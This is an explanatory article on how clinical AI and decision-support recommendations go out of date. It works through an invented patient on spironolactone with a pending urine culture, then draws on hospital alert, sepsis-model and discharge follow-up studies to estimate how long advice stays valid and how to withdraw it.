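# How long an AI recommendation stays valid as the situation changes

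## How a recommendation goes out of date

An AI system that advises on a patient bases its advice on the patient's record at one moment. People read the advice later, and often act on it later still. In a hospital, this delay can last from minutes to days, during which blood tests come back, drugs take effect, and patients change wards or go home. A *stale recommendation* is advice that was right when given but that nobody would give on the current facts. Guarding against it means deciding when advice should expire, which events should trigger a new review before then, and which staff need to hear about the change.

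### Decision support in a hospital

Clinical decision support refers to computerized tools that help clinicians make decisions. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* quotes a definition in which the software matches a patient's characteristics against a computerized store of medical knowledge and returns an assessment or recommendation. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates the first such systems to the 1980s. Most now run inside the electronic health record, the database that holds a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions.

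Much of this advice reaches staff as *alerts*, which are messages that the computer generates, often in response to something the user has just done. *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why*, a survey of Dutch family doctors, gives the example of a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with a known allergy to it. An *interruptive alert* stops the user's work until the user responds, while users see a passive one only if they look. To *override* an alert is to dismiss it without following its advice, which clinicians often do for good reasons.

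The allergy warning is one of the drug-safety rules, which check a new prescription for allergies, duplicates, dosing errors and interactions with the patient's other drugs. The check typically runs when the clinician places the order. A prescription that passes on Monday may be dangerous by Wednesday because the patient's kidneys have begun to fail, but a rule tied to the order will not run again unless somebody has built it to do so.

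Risk scores work differently because the computer keeps recalculating them. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a statistical model from Epic, a large vendor of health records. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital set it up. Every 15 minutes the model turns 31 measures from the record into a number between 0 and 100, representing the risk that the patient will soon need an emergency team or intensive care, have a cardiac arrest, or die. When the number reaches 65, the system alerts the patient's nurse and physician, who meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. Another commercial score, the Visensia Safety Index, runs every minute on continuously monitored vital signs (*Comparing Continuous with Periodic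 Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration*). In both systems a new number automatically replaces the old one, but it doesn't undo any alert the old number triggered or any decision the team made because of it.

The newest systems are language models that read the patient's chart. Since September 2026, clinicians have been able to query a patient's Epic record through ChatGPT for Healthcare, asking about recent medication changes, laboratory results or unresolved problems, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). Some hospitals run their own systems. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Belgian university hospital that summarizes charts, finds information and drafts notes. A language model typically answers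 once, in prose, and a clinician may paste the answer into a note that colleagues will read for days. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the Epic connection as read-only, so the model cannot change the record or place orders. This protects patients from some mistakes, but it also means the model cannot use the connection to remove an answer that has gone out of date.

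### An invented patient

The patient in this example is invented. She has heart failure with a weakened left ventricle, takes spironolactone for it, and comes into the hospital with what looks like a urinary infection. On the day she arrives, day 0, her blood potassium is 5.8 millimoles per liter (mmol/L), where a normal reading is roughly 3.5 to 5.0. An AI system reads her chart and gives two pieces of advice:

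- Advice A: withhold spironolactone while potassium is above 5.5.
- Advice B: continue the current antibiotic while the urine culture is pending.

Spironolactone blocks aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to salt and water and shed potassium, so the body loses salt and water and keeps potassium. Pfizer's label, *ALDACTONE (spironolactone) tablets for oral use*, lists the drug for patients like her "to increase survival", to control swelling and to keep them out of the hospital. The same effect can raise potassium too far, a condition called hyperkalemia, which can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill. The label includes an instruction to lower the dose or stop the drug if this occurs.

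The 5.5 threshold in advice A is reasonable, but others are possible. A position statement of the Polish Society of Nephrology, *Pharmacological Nephroprotection in Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, suggests reducing or stopping spironolactone when potassium is above 5.5, continuing to measure potassium, and possibly resuming later at a lower dose. The statement rests on expert opinion and concerns people with kidney disease and diabetes. The protocol of a trial in kidney disease, *Low-dose spironolactone and cardiovascular outcomes in moderate stage chronic kidney disease*, only reduced the dose when potassium was between 5.5 and 5.9 and withheld the drug from 6.0. A careful doctor following that protocol would have kept the invented patient on a smaller dose. The example only requires advice A to be defensible on day 0, and it still was.

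Advice B depends on a urine culture, which takes time because the laboratory has to grow whatever bacteria are in the sample and then test which antibiotics stop them. Doctors usually start treatment on a best guess while they wait. Until the laboratory reports, the culture is a *pending result*, meaning a test that someone has ordered or taken but that has no answer yet.

| Day | What happens | Advice A (withhold spironolactone) | Advice B (continue the antibiotic) |
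|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Potassium 5.8; urine sent for culture | Right | Right |
| 2 | Potassium 4.6 | Stale | Right |
| 3 | She goes home | Stale | Right, with the culture still pending |
| 4 | Culture shows bacteria resistant to her antibiotic | Stale | Stale |

Suppose nobody revisits advice A. Its condition, potassium above 5.5, stopped being true on day 2, but an order or note may contain only the words "hold spironolactone". The patient goes home without the drug, her family doctor assumes the hospital stopped it for a lasting reason, and she loses a treatment that prolongs life in people with heart failure. Nothing will alert anyone to the mistake, and any harm will look like her heart failure getting worse some months later.

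The opposite instruction, to restart at the old dose, does not follow from the 4.6 either. An older label, the FDA's *Aldactone spironolactone tablets, USP*, gives half-lives of roughly 14 to 17 hours for the drug's main active breakdown products in healthy volunteers. If she took her last tablet on day 0, about a tenth of these would be left 48 hours later. The 4.6 therefore reflects her potassium largely without the drug, and the level could rise again once she resumes it. In *Practical Implementation of Steroidal and Nonsteroidal Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists*, Michos, Ambrosy and Fonarow (2026) explicitly allow a restart below 5.5 for eplerenone, a related drug. For spironolactone they say only that the prescriber should reduce or stop it while treating the high potassium. So someone has to make a new decision on day 2, perhaps to restart at a lower dose and repeat the blood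 test within the week.

Stale advice B would hurt her sooner. From day 4 the hospital's computer has a culture result showing that her antibiotic does not work against her bacteria. She is at home, still taking it, and the infection may spread to her kidneys or blood. Her discharge was also a *handoff*, the transfer of responsibility for a patient from one clinician or team to another. The doctor who ordered the culture may believe that she is now the family doctor's patient, and the family doctor may not know that the culture exists. Researchers have studied results that come back after discharge as a hazard, whether or not AI is involved.

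### Four ways of going stale

Advice A went out of date because the patient's condition changed. Her potassium fell, so the reason for withholding the drug no longer applied. Most hospital advice can go out of date this way, because treatment is meant to change the facts the doctors based their advice on.

Advice B went out of date because an awaited test result arrived. The patient's body may not have changed between day 3 and day 4, and the bacteria may well have been resistant from the beginning, but the hospital had new information. This is easier to foresee than a change in the patient, because on day 0 everyone could name the test that might overturn the advice and say roughly when the result was due.

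Advice also expires when someone has carried it out or when the time for it has passed. Suppose the AI had added on day 0, "Repeat the potassium tomorrow morning." Once a nurse has drawn the blood, the instruction is complete, and if it stays on the task list, the next shift may draw the blood again. Risk alerts are useful only for a limited time. Gallo and colleagues explain that Stanford tested its score for predicting emergencies 6 to 18 hours ahead so that the team would have time to prevent them. If a physician first opens such an alert the following evening, the hours it covered are already over, whatever the patient's score is by then.

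Finally, medical knowledge can change while the chart stays the same. On August 28, 2026, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) published new heart failure guidelines. They give spironolactone's class of drugs a Class I recommendation, the strongest grade, in chronic heart failure regardless of ejection fraction, a measure of how much blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Under the society's 2021 guidelines, these drugs were only something doctors might consider for a patient with a mildly reduced ejection fraction. An AI note from August 27 that called spironolactone optional for such a patient was out of date the next day, though nothing had been added to the chart. The review by Michos and colleagues, dated four weeks later on September 25, still lists the 2021 wording. A language model that looked up the newest review on the subject that week would have repeated the superseded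 advice.

### Wrong from the start, or wrong later

Some advice is already wrong when it is given. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation of a model built into the records of primary care clinics in Kenya, describes cases in which the model expanded an acronym or a drug name into the wrong words. If a system had misread the invented patient's drug list in that way on day 0, the error would not have been caused by the passage of time. An expiry date would limit how long the mistake stood, but the same model might repeat it if asked again.

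Let *x* be the information available about the patient, *k* current medical knowledge, and *g*(*x*, *k*) the advice a competent clinician would give based on both. Advice *r*, given at time 0, was wrong from the start if *r* ≠ *g*(*x*₀, *k*₀). It is stale at a later time *t* if *r* = *g*(*x*₀, *k*₀) but *r* ≠ *g*(*x*ₜ, *k*ₜ).

*x* stands for information, not the true state of her body, so advice B counts as right on day 0 even if the bacteria were already resistant, since nobody could have known yet. If the culture report had been in her chart on day 0 and the model had overlooked it, the same advice would have been wrong from the start. The definition also ignores changes that don't affect which advice is right. Dozens of new values, such as temperatures, meals and nursing notes, may enter her record between day 0 and day 2, but advice A stays right until her potassium comes down.

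A stale recommendation is also different from an aging model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews how medical models get worse over the years. *Model drift* is a loss of performance that occurs, for instance, when patients and practice move away from the data used to train the model. *Knowledge staleness* is a growing mismatch between the model and current guidelines or science. The remedies the paper discusses include retraining the model and letting it look up current documents. These help with the model's next answer but don't change one already written in a note, so a hospital could retrain its model every night and still send the invented patient home on advice A.

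### The two errors, and terms for managing them

A hospital can leave stale advice standing, with the harms just described, or it can check and announce too much. At one calculation every 15 minutes, a risk score runs 96 times a day for each patient, or 2,880 times on a ward of 30. These runs take little computing, but if even a small share of them sent a message to a nurse, nurses would have to divide their attention among the messages and their other work. *Alert fatigue* is the fall in people's response to alerts as they receive more of them, or more that do not matter. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two possible mechanisms. Overload occurs when people lack the time or attention to sort useful alerts from useless ones, and desensitization occurs when repeated exposure dulls their response. In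 either case, a needless message makes people less likely to respond to the next one, which may be the one about the resistant bacteria.

Whether to check a recommendation again and whether to tell anyone the result are therefore separate decisions. *Re-evaluation* means working out the recommendation again from current facts, whether or not the system tells anyone. *Withdrawal* means marking a recommendation as no longer valid and removing it from wherever people would act on it. On day 2, a system could silently re-evaluate advice A, find that it no longer held and take it off the order screen. Someone would still need to be told, because they would have to decide whether to restart the drug.

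A *time limit*, or shelf life, is the time after which nobody may act on a recommendation without a new check. A *trigger* is an event that forces a new check before then, as the potassium result should on day 2 and the culture report on day 4. The check can be one of two kinds. A *condition check* tests whether the facts that justify the recommendation still hold, which for advice A means testing whether potassium is still above 5.5. A *version check* tests whether anything in the underlying record has changed, relevant or not. A version check can be done without knowing why the system gave the advice, but every newly recorded temperature would count as a change.

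To limit repeated messages, designers can add a *silent window*, a set period after an alert when the system sends no more alerts about the same patient. This window can easily bring back the first error. If a message about the invented patient's potassium on day 2 started a 72-hour window, the system would send no alert on day 4, when the laboratory reported that her antibiotic was not working.

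## Measuring how long recommendations stay right

Advice A lasted two days only because the example has the patient's potassium fall on day 2. To set an expiry time for such advice, a hospital needs to know how long it lasts in real patients, which it can roughly estimate from records it already keeps. Software that rechecks its rules every day keeps a dated record of which warnings still apply and which have cleared.

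### A week of alerts in a Dutch hospital

Zwietering, Linkens and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision support system supported interventions in hospitalized older patients*, followed that trail at Zuyderland Medical Centre, a large teaching hospital in the Netherlands. The hospital's software checks every inpatient daily against 80 rules, which combine prescriptions with age and laboratory results. A rule turns red when a pharmacist needs to review the patient's drugs and green when no action is needed. The potassium rule turns red when a patient on a relevant drug has a reading above 5.5 or below 3.0 mmol/L, so the invented patient would have triggered it on day 0.

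The study covered 3,574 patients aged 60 and over who stayed in the hospital in 2018. (The paper's table of patient characteristics gives 3,754, which fits its count of men better.) These patients triggered 8,073 red alerts, about 90 percent of which came from the 20 rules that fired most often. Every alert was red on day 0 by definition, and for each of the next seven days the researchers calculated the share that had turned green, which they call "resolved".

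For most rules this share peaked on day 4 or 5 and then leveled off or fell. A few, such as the rule on long courses of antibiotics, kept climbing until day 7. The rules differed much more in the share of alerts that ever resolved. More than 70 percent resolved for potassium and for anticoagulants, but fewer than 25 percent did for levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, in patients with poor kidney function. Zwietering and colleagues suspect that doctors considered some rules less important, since clinicians often tolerate a moderate loss of kidney function for a short time to get the benefit of a drug. If so, some of the alerts that stayed unresolved for a week were advice that a competent clinician would never have given, and how long they lasted is weak evidence of how long good advice lasts.

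By day 2, 68.6 percent of potassium alerts without a pharmacist's intervention had resolved, compared with 73.6 percent of those with one. An intervention here means that the pharmacist discussed the alert in detail with the doctor, or that one of them acted after such a discussion. The small gap doesn't show that potassium corrects itself, because a doctor who never heard from the pharmacist could see the same blood result and change the dose, and the pharmacists presumably pursued the alerts that worried them most. The 68.6 percent is therefore how often a warning became redundant under ordinary care. That is the useful figure for judging an AI system's advice, because ordinary care continues around the AI too.

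In several earlier trials of software for reviewing older patients' drugs, the advice came once, 48 to 72 hours into the hospital stay. Zwietering and colleagues suggest that large trials failed to show a benefit partly because many of the drug problems resolve whether or not anyone intervenes.

### From a percentage to a half-life

Turning the potassium figure into a rate takes one assumption, which is that a recommendation still standing has the same chance of lapsing in the next hour however old it is. If λ is the rate per day, the share still right after *t* days is

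*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

After two days 31.4 percent of the alerts were still red, so e^(−2λ) = 0.314 and λ = −ln(0.314) / 2, or about 0.58 a day. The half-life, the time in which half the recommendations lapse, is ln 2 / λ, or about 1.2 days. The formula gives 44 percent lapsing on the first day, rather than 58 percent, because the rate applies only to recommendations that are still valid, and their number falls during the day.

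The paper singles out four other rules for which the pharmacist's involvement seemed to matter on one particular day. The same formula gives a half-life for each.

| Rule | Day | Resolved without pharmacist | Resolved with pharmacist | Half-life without pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium level | 2 | 68.6% | 73.6% | 1.2 days |
| Meropenem (antibiotic), poor kidney function | 2 | 8.9% | 31.8% | 15 days |
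| Levetiracetam, poor kidney function | 3 | 9.8% | 13.5% | 20 days |
| Switch flucloxacillin (antibiotic) from drip to tablets | 1 | 3.3% | 16.1% | 21 days |
| Pramipexole (Parkinson's drug), poor kidney function | 6 | 5% | 35.3% | 81 days |

Half-lives at one hospital, using one piece of software, thus range from about a day to nearly three months. The exact values of the long ones are unreliable because they extrapolate well beyond a week of data, and the meropenem rule began with only 97 alerts. The differences between the two middle columns are also weaker evidence than they look. If the researchers compared all 20 rules on all seven days, chance alone would produce about seven differences that met the usual threshold for significance, and they report five. But a system that gave potassium advice and levetiracetam advice the same expiry time would clearly be wrong about at least one of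 them.

The "resolved" figure also mixes advice that lapsed by itself with advice that someone followed, because a rule turns green either when a new blood test comes back normal or when somebody changes the dose. A green rule can turn red again, so each day's percentage shows only the alerts' status on that day, and some alerts counted as red on day 5 may have been green on day 3.

An alert's status became "unknown" when a patient went home or a doctor stopped the drug. Zwietering and colleagues excluded these alerts because the data did not show which of the two had happened. This particularly affects advice A, because a doctor who follows it stops the spironolactone, and the alert may then be excluded when it should count as advice that the doctor carried out. Suppose a quarter of all potassium alerts were unknown by day 2. The resolved share would be 76 percent if all of those had lapsed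 and 51 percent if none had, so the half-life could be anywhere between 1.0 and 1.9 days.

The constant rate is a simplification that doesn't fit the whole week of data. At 0.58 a day, 94 percent of potassium alerts should resolve by day 5 and 98 percent by day 7, but the curves for most rules flatten out around day 4 or 5 with many alerts still red. This is probably because the alerts come from a mixture of patients. One patient's potassium returns to normal after a single change of dose, while another's stays high for weeks because the kidneys are failing. Once the quick cases have resolved, the remaining alerts resolve more slowly than the average rate suggests.

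How often the ward draws blood also affects the estimate, because the alert stays red if nobody repeats the test. Advice will seem to last longer on a ward that checks potassium every other day than on one that checks daily, even if the patients are identical.

### Survival curves

A *survival curve* plots the share of recommendations still right against the time since the system gave them. Its shape comes from the lapses in the data, so it doesn't assume a constant rate. The usual way to draw one, the Kaplan–Meier method, also handles *censored* cases, such as patients who leave the hospital before anyone knows whether their recommendations will lapse. The method includes these patients for as long as the hospital can observe them, then removes them from the group without counting a lapse.

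In an invented example, 40 of 100 potassium recommendations lapse on day 1. That evening, 20 of the remaining 60 patients go home. On day 2, 16 of the 40 recommendations still under observation lapse. The method multiplies the share that got through day 1 (60 out of 100) by the share that got through day 2 (24 out of 40), which gives 36 percent still right. Removing the 20 discharged patients from the calculation, as Zwietering and colleagues did with their unknowns, gives 24 out of 80, or 30 percent. Assuming that all 20 of their recommendations were still right gives 44 percent.

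The method assumes that advice for discharged patients would stay right for as long as advice for those who remain in hospital. That is doubtful, because doctors send people home when they are getting better, and advice for a recovering patient is probably closer to going out of date. Advice also still applies after discharge. The invented patient went home with advice B, and the hospital would have to link her record to results that arrived after she left to see when that advice stopped being right.

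Once a doctor has stopped the spironolactone, a change in the patient's potassium can no longer make "withhold spironolactone" lapse, because the doctor has already carried it out. Treating this as censoring would estimate how long the advice would stay right if nobody ever acted on it. It is better to record it as a separate kind of ending, which statisticians call a competing event, and to report how many recommendations end in each way.

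Most of this work can be automated. In *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts*, Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues (2024) studied alerts at Heidelberg University Hospital, where alerts appear in a window that doctors may not open. They divided each patient's stay into 24-hour intervals and compared the alerts in each interval with those in the next. They counted an alert as "absent" if it disappeared while the prescription continued, and as "persistent" if it remained until the patient left or the prescription ended. When a patient moves to another ward, the hospital's system pauses the prescriptions until a doctor reactivates them, so alerts vanish for a few hours and come back. With shorter intervals, the analysis would have counted these temporary gaps as lapses.

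Of 11,428 alerts, 56.1 percent disappeared, and the median alert stayed on display for three days. The median was one day for drug allergies, two for interactions between drugs and four for drugs that are risky in older people. These durations probably underestimate how long the advice stayed right, because they count alerts still showing at discharge as ending then. A Kaplan–Meier curve from the same logs would treat those alerts as censored and give longer estimates.

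Hospitals can also use their logs to measure how soon clinicians read reports. Cruz-Correia, Wyatt and colleagues (2010), in *Determinants of frequency and longevity of hospital encounters' data use*, analyzed 656,583 views of clinical reports at a hospital in Porto. For reports from inpatient stays, half the views came more than 4.8 days after the report became available, and a quarter came after more than two months. With a half-life of 1.2 days, only about 6 percent of potassium advice would still be right after 4.8 days. The comparison is rough, because assuming a constant rate overstates how much advice has expired by then, and because nearly all the Porto views were of laboratory reports, which don't go out of date as advice does. But if clinicians read AI notes on a roughly similar schedule, much of the short-lived advice in them will have expired before a typical reader sees it.

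### Predictions that are true but too late

A prediction can also become less useful while remaining true. *Sepsis*, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the best-studied case, because early treatment saves lives and many hospitals run software to predict it. A warning that a patient is developing sepsis is most useful before treatment starts. A warning that comes an hour after the first dose of antibiotics may be just as accurate, but the doctors have already acted.

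Researchers usually grade these models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that a model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when the scoring stopped. They examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, using the first version of Epic's sepsis model and taking each patient's highest score up to a cutoff. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they kept only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they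 kept only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis). At the hospital's alert threshold, the share of sepsis cases the model caught fell from 79 percent to 38 percent and then to 20 percent.

In 84.8 percent of sepsis cases, one of those orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score. Accuracy was also lower before treatment because the record contains less information early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders lost accuracy before treatment too, though less, falling from 0.60 to 0.51.

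In 2022, Epic released a second version, which is built differently and can be tuned on a hospital's own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations were using it, while more than 100 still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. When the researchers moved the time cutoff back to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, it fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The 0.80 was at Michigan, where the first version had done no better than chance before treatment. The two studies define sepsis differently, which may explain part of that gain, but Wong and colleagues also ran the old model on the same patients, and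 the new one did better at every site.

The model's lead over the clinicians was short. The median gap between a correct alert and the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis was 1.4 hours at Emory in Atlanta, 3.2 at MetroHealth, 3.4 at Oregon Health & Science University and 7.1 at Michigan. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts had practically no lead. These figures exclude the cases the model missed, which were 40 percent of the total at the threshold the researchers chose. The alerts were also live, so one may have prompted a doctor to order a culture. In that case, the gap measures how quickly the doctor responded, not when the doctor would have suspected sepsis unaided.

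Running the model silently avoids that problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this for 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals around Boston, and in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* they report a median warning of 3.4 hours before the onset of sepsis. They also repeated Kamran's test. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, dropping the scores that followed a blood culture or an intravenous antibiotic made no difference, but dropping those that followed the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly. That is hard to reconcile with the drop in AUROC, although a second measure, which gives more weight to false alarms, improved when the same scores were dropped.

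All the main AUROC figures so far come from grading the model once per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an untuned copy of version 2 on 31,951 hospitalizations, both per patient and at each hour of the stay. The per-patient AUROC was 0.86. The hourly AUROC, which measured how well recent scores distinguished the patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours, was 0.62. The per-patient method makes the model look better because it takes a sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. The lower figure is the relevant one for a nurse who sees a score at 3 p.m. and wants to know about that evening. Among the cases the model did flag in advance, the median warning was two hours.

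A sepsis alert therefore stops being useful when it becomes false or when it comes too late to change anything, whichever happens first. To measure lateness, a hospital can record the time from each correct alert until a clinician first orders a test or treatment for sepsis. As before, it can plot these times as a survival curve, which here shows the share of alerts with no such order yet. At Emory, clinicians had placed an order for half of the alerts after 1.4 hours, and at Michigan it took five times as long to reach half. An expiry time that suited Michigan would keep many Emory alerts active for hours after treatment had begun, which is a reason to base time limits on local data.

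### The slower clock of medical practice

Survival curves can also measure how long medical recommendations last, over months or years. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) kept its COVID-19 guidelines under continuous review from March 2020. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) plots Kaplan–Meier curves for 1,182 recommendations from those guidelines, censoring the ones still in place at the end of August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it. Drug recommendations lasted a median of 335 days, and NICE changed or withdrew a quarter of them within 161 days. NICE took an average of 29 days to publish a change after the first sign that one might be needed, and readers saw the old text in the meantime.

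Assuming a constant rate can also be misleading. Across all the recommendations, McFarlane and colleagues found about 0.0015 updates or withdrawals per recommendation per day, which would mean a half-life of 448 days. The actual median was almost 300 days longer. NICE updated or withdrew a quarter of the recommendations in the six weeks between day 739 and day 781, probably because it processed them in batches. The curve records any change to NICE's text, and some changes only repaired a link. COVID-19 was also an unusually fast-moving subject; an earlier analysis of whole NICE guidelines found a median life of 60 months.

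Medical practice can change faster than the guidelines. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, compared the tests and treatments that doctors at Stanford University Hospital ordered in 2009 and 2012. For each common reason for admission, they ranked the orders most closely associated with it, then scored the agreement between the two years' lists from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), giving the most weight to the top of the list. Chemotherapy, which follows fixed protocols, scored 0.67. Pneumonia scored 0.35, largely because the 2009 list included many tests and treatments for that year's swine flu pandemic. The invented patient's two problems were not especially stable either, with heart failure scoring 0.40 and urinary tract disorders 0.30.

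The researchers then trained a simple program to predict what doctors would order for patients admitted in 2013. Data from 2012 gave better predictions than data from 2009, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.89, and adding the years in between did not help. In a 2017 follow-up, a single month of 2012 data gave better predictions than all twelve months of 2009 data. Older records improved the predictions only when the program gave them less weight as they aged, halving it about every four months.

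The four-month figure describes how quickly past orders lost value for predicting new ones, not whether the orders were right, since common practice can be wrong. About a third of the doctors and other staff who placed orders at Stanford left each year, so some of the change may reflect new people with different habits. Even so, the program trained only on 2009 data predicted the 2013 orders better than the hospital's order sets, the standard bundles of tests and treatments that its experts had written by hand.

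Data with a four-month half-life loses about 4 percent of its weight over a week in the hospital, so for most inpatients, their own condition will change enough to make the advice outdated long before medical practice does. An entry on a discharge medication list can stay in place for a year, which is long enough for both the patient's condition and medical practice to change.

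## Recording what a recommendation depends on

A half-life describes recommendations as a group. To withdraw a particular recommendation when the facts behind it change, software needs a list of those facts, and most advice in a patient's record doesn't include one. For example, when a patient goes home with test results pending, the doctor who ordered the test usually knows which plan the result could overturn, but often doesn't record that link for anyone else.

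### Results that arrive after the patient has left

A real patient had an experience much like the invented one's. *Interventions to Improve Follow-Up of Laboratory Test Results Pending at Discharge* (Whitehead, Williams and colleagues, 2018) retells the case of a man who was treated in a hospital for a urinary infection and sent home on trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Two days later, his urine culture showed that his bacteria were resistant to the drug. Nobody at the hospital reviewed the report or forwarded it to his own doctor, so he kept taking the drug. He came back with severe sepsis and spent another seven days in the hospital before recovering on the right antibiotic.

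*Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (2005) gives an idea of how common such gaps are. The researchers followed 2,644 consecutive patients who went home from two academic hospitals in early 2004. Of these, 1,095 (41 percent) had a total of 2,033 results come back after they left. A physician reviewer judged 191 of the results (9.4 percent) potentially actionable, meaning they might call for a change in care. The researchers asked the patients' doctors about 155 of these and got answers about 105. The doctors had been unaware of 65 of them, which the paper reports as 61.6 percent.

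Once the doctors knew about the 65 results, they agreed that 24 were actionable and 8 urgent. If those answers were typical of all 191 results, doctors missed about 44 that they would have wanted to act on, or one for every 60 patients who went home. The study could not show whether the missed results harmed anyone.

A patient's next doctor learns about a hospital stay mostly from the discharge summary. *Adequacy of Hospital Discharge Summaries in Documenting Tests with Pending Results* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2009) examined the summaries of 668 patients with pending test results. The summaries mentioned 482 of the 2,927 pending tests, or 16 percent. Three-quarters of the summaries mentioned none, and a third did not say who would provide follow-up care. Experienced doctors left out as much as junior ones, so the cause is probably the way hospitals produce summaries rather than a lack of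 training.

### Knowing about a result and acting on it

An obvious remedy is to email doctors when a pending result becomes final. Dalal and colleagues built a system that did this at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and tested it in a randomized trial on patients who went home between June 2011 and May 2012. The emails went to the hospital physician in charge at discharge, and to the family doctor if that doctor belonged to the hospital's network. The trial assigned doctors, not patients, to the email group or to usual care. Reviewers then identified 253 actionable results and searched the patients' records for evidence that someone had acted on each one.

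*More on Tests Pending at Discharge* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2018) reports that doctors documented an action for 60.7 percent of these results in the email group and 56.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was small and could have missed a moderate benefit. A rough 95 percent interval for the effect runs from 8 percentage points worse to 17 better, even without the extra uncertainty from randomizing doctors. The emails did shorten the median time to a documented action from 14 days to 9, but that is still a long time for a patient to take an antibiotic that isn't working.

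About 40 percent of the actionable results across both groups combined had no documented follow-up. These included 25 abnormal vitamin levels, which a doctor might reasonably have decided not to follow up, but also six malignancies and four positive cultures. Some doctors may have phoned the patient without recording the call.

An earlier study of the same emails, which Whitehead and colleagues include in their review, found that the emails raised hospital physicians' awareness of results by 38 percentage points. The emails therefore increased awareness far more than action. The effect on action was clearer for patients whose family doctor was in the network, for whom documented action rose from 50 to 70 percent. The other two-thirds of patients had a family doctor outside the network, whom the system could not email. The in-network patients were one of several subgroups, so the finding is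 tentative, but it suggests that a message helps most when it reaches someone who is still looking after the patient.

*A Systematic Review of Interventions to Follow-Up Test Results Pending at Discharge* (Darragh, Bodley and colleagues, 2018) covers the literature up to November 2016 and includes nine controlled studies. Six tested discharge templates with a space for pending tests, and three of those significantly improved documentation. Two tested email alerts, and both improved doctors' awareness and their documentation of what they did next. None of the nine measured whether patients came to less harm from delayed follow-up. Whitehead and colleagues, reviewing much the same literature, rated the evidence for templates, teaching and emails as only "suggestive", too weak for a formal recommendation. Doctors using one template in their review recorded fewer of the important results that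 had already come back.

One of the email trials is more encouraging for cases like advice B. It covered only microbiology results, such as cultures, and the odds of documented follow-up were about three times as high with the alerts as without. When a culture shows resistance, the obvious response is to change the antibiotic, whereas a low vitamin level may not need a response. That may be why alerts about cultures led to action when alerts covering every kind of test mostly did not.

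More recent work at the University of Chicago shows that a complete list achieves little alone. *Automating a Pending Labs List Into Discharge Summaries*, by Aniemeka, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a tool that automatically adds a list of all pending laboratory results to the summary. The share of summaries with a full list rose from 26.9 percent to 90.4 percent. But doctors were no more likely to write a follow-up note about the results, apart from a slight increase for abnormal ones that could be due to chance.

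### One owner for each result

Someone who reads a list of pending tests may still think that following up the results is another person's job. Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, surveyed doctors at a children's hospital in Virginia after a missed urine culture there had ended with a child in intensive care. Only 3 of 25 hospitalists (doctors who work only with inpatients) and 2 of 25 residents said it was always or often clear who should follow up a pending result.

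*Improving the Timeliness of Test Result Management After Discharge*, by Port, Luong and colleagues, describes a set of changes that the same hospital then tried. The physician who admitted the patient became responsible for the results, with a named backup. All results went into a shared electronic pool, which a doctor reviewed every day, and the team sorted them into four groups by urgency. The share of results that doctors dealt with within 36 hours rose from 53 percent to 98 percent, and the median time to mark one as done fell from 426 hours to about 10.

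There was no comparison group, and the hospital changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the named owner. A result can also be marked as done without being acted on well. But the gain was much larger than in any of the email trials, and the work took hospitalists about ten minutes a day. Eleven percent of the results were abnormal, and 4 percent of those, or about one in 230 of all results, needed an immediate change in treatment, so most of that time went on results that did not.

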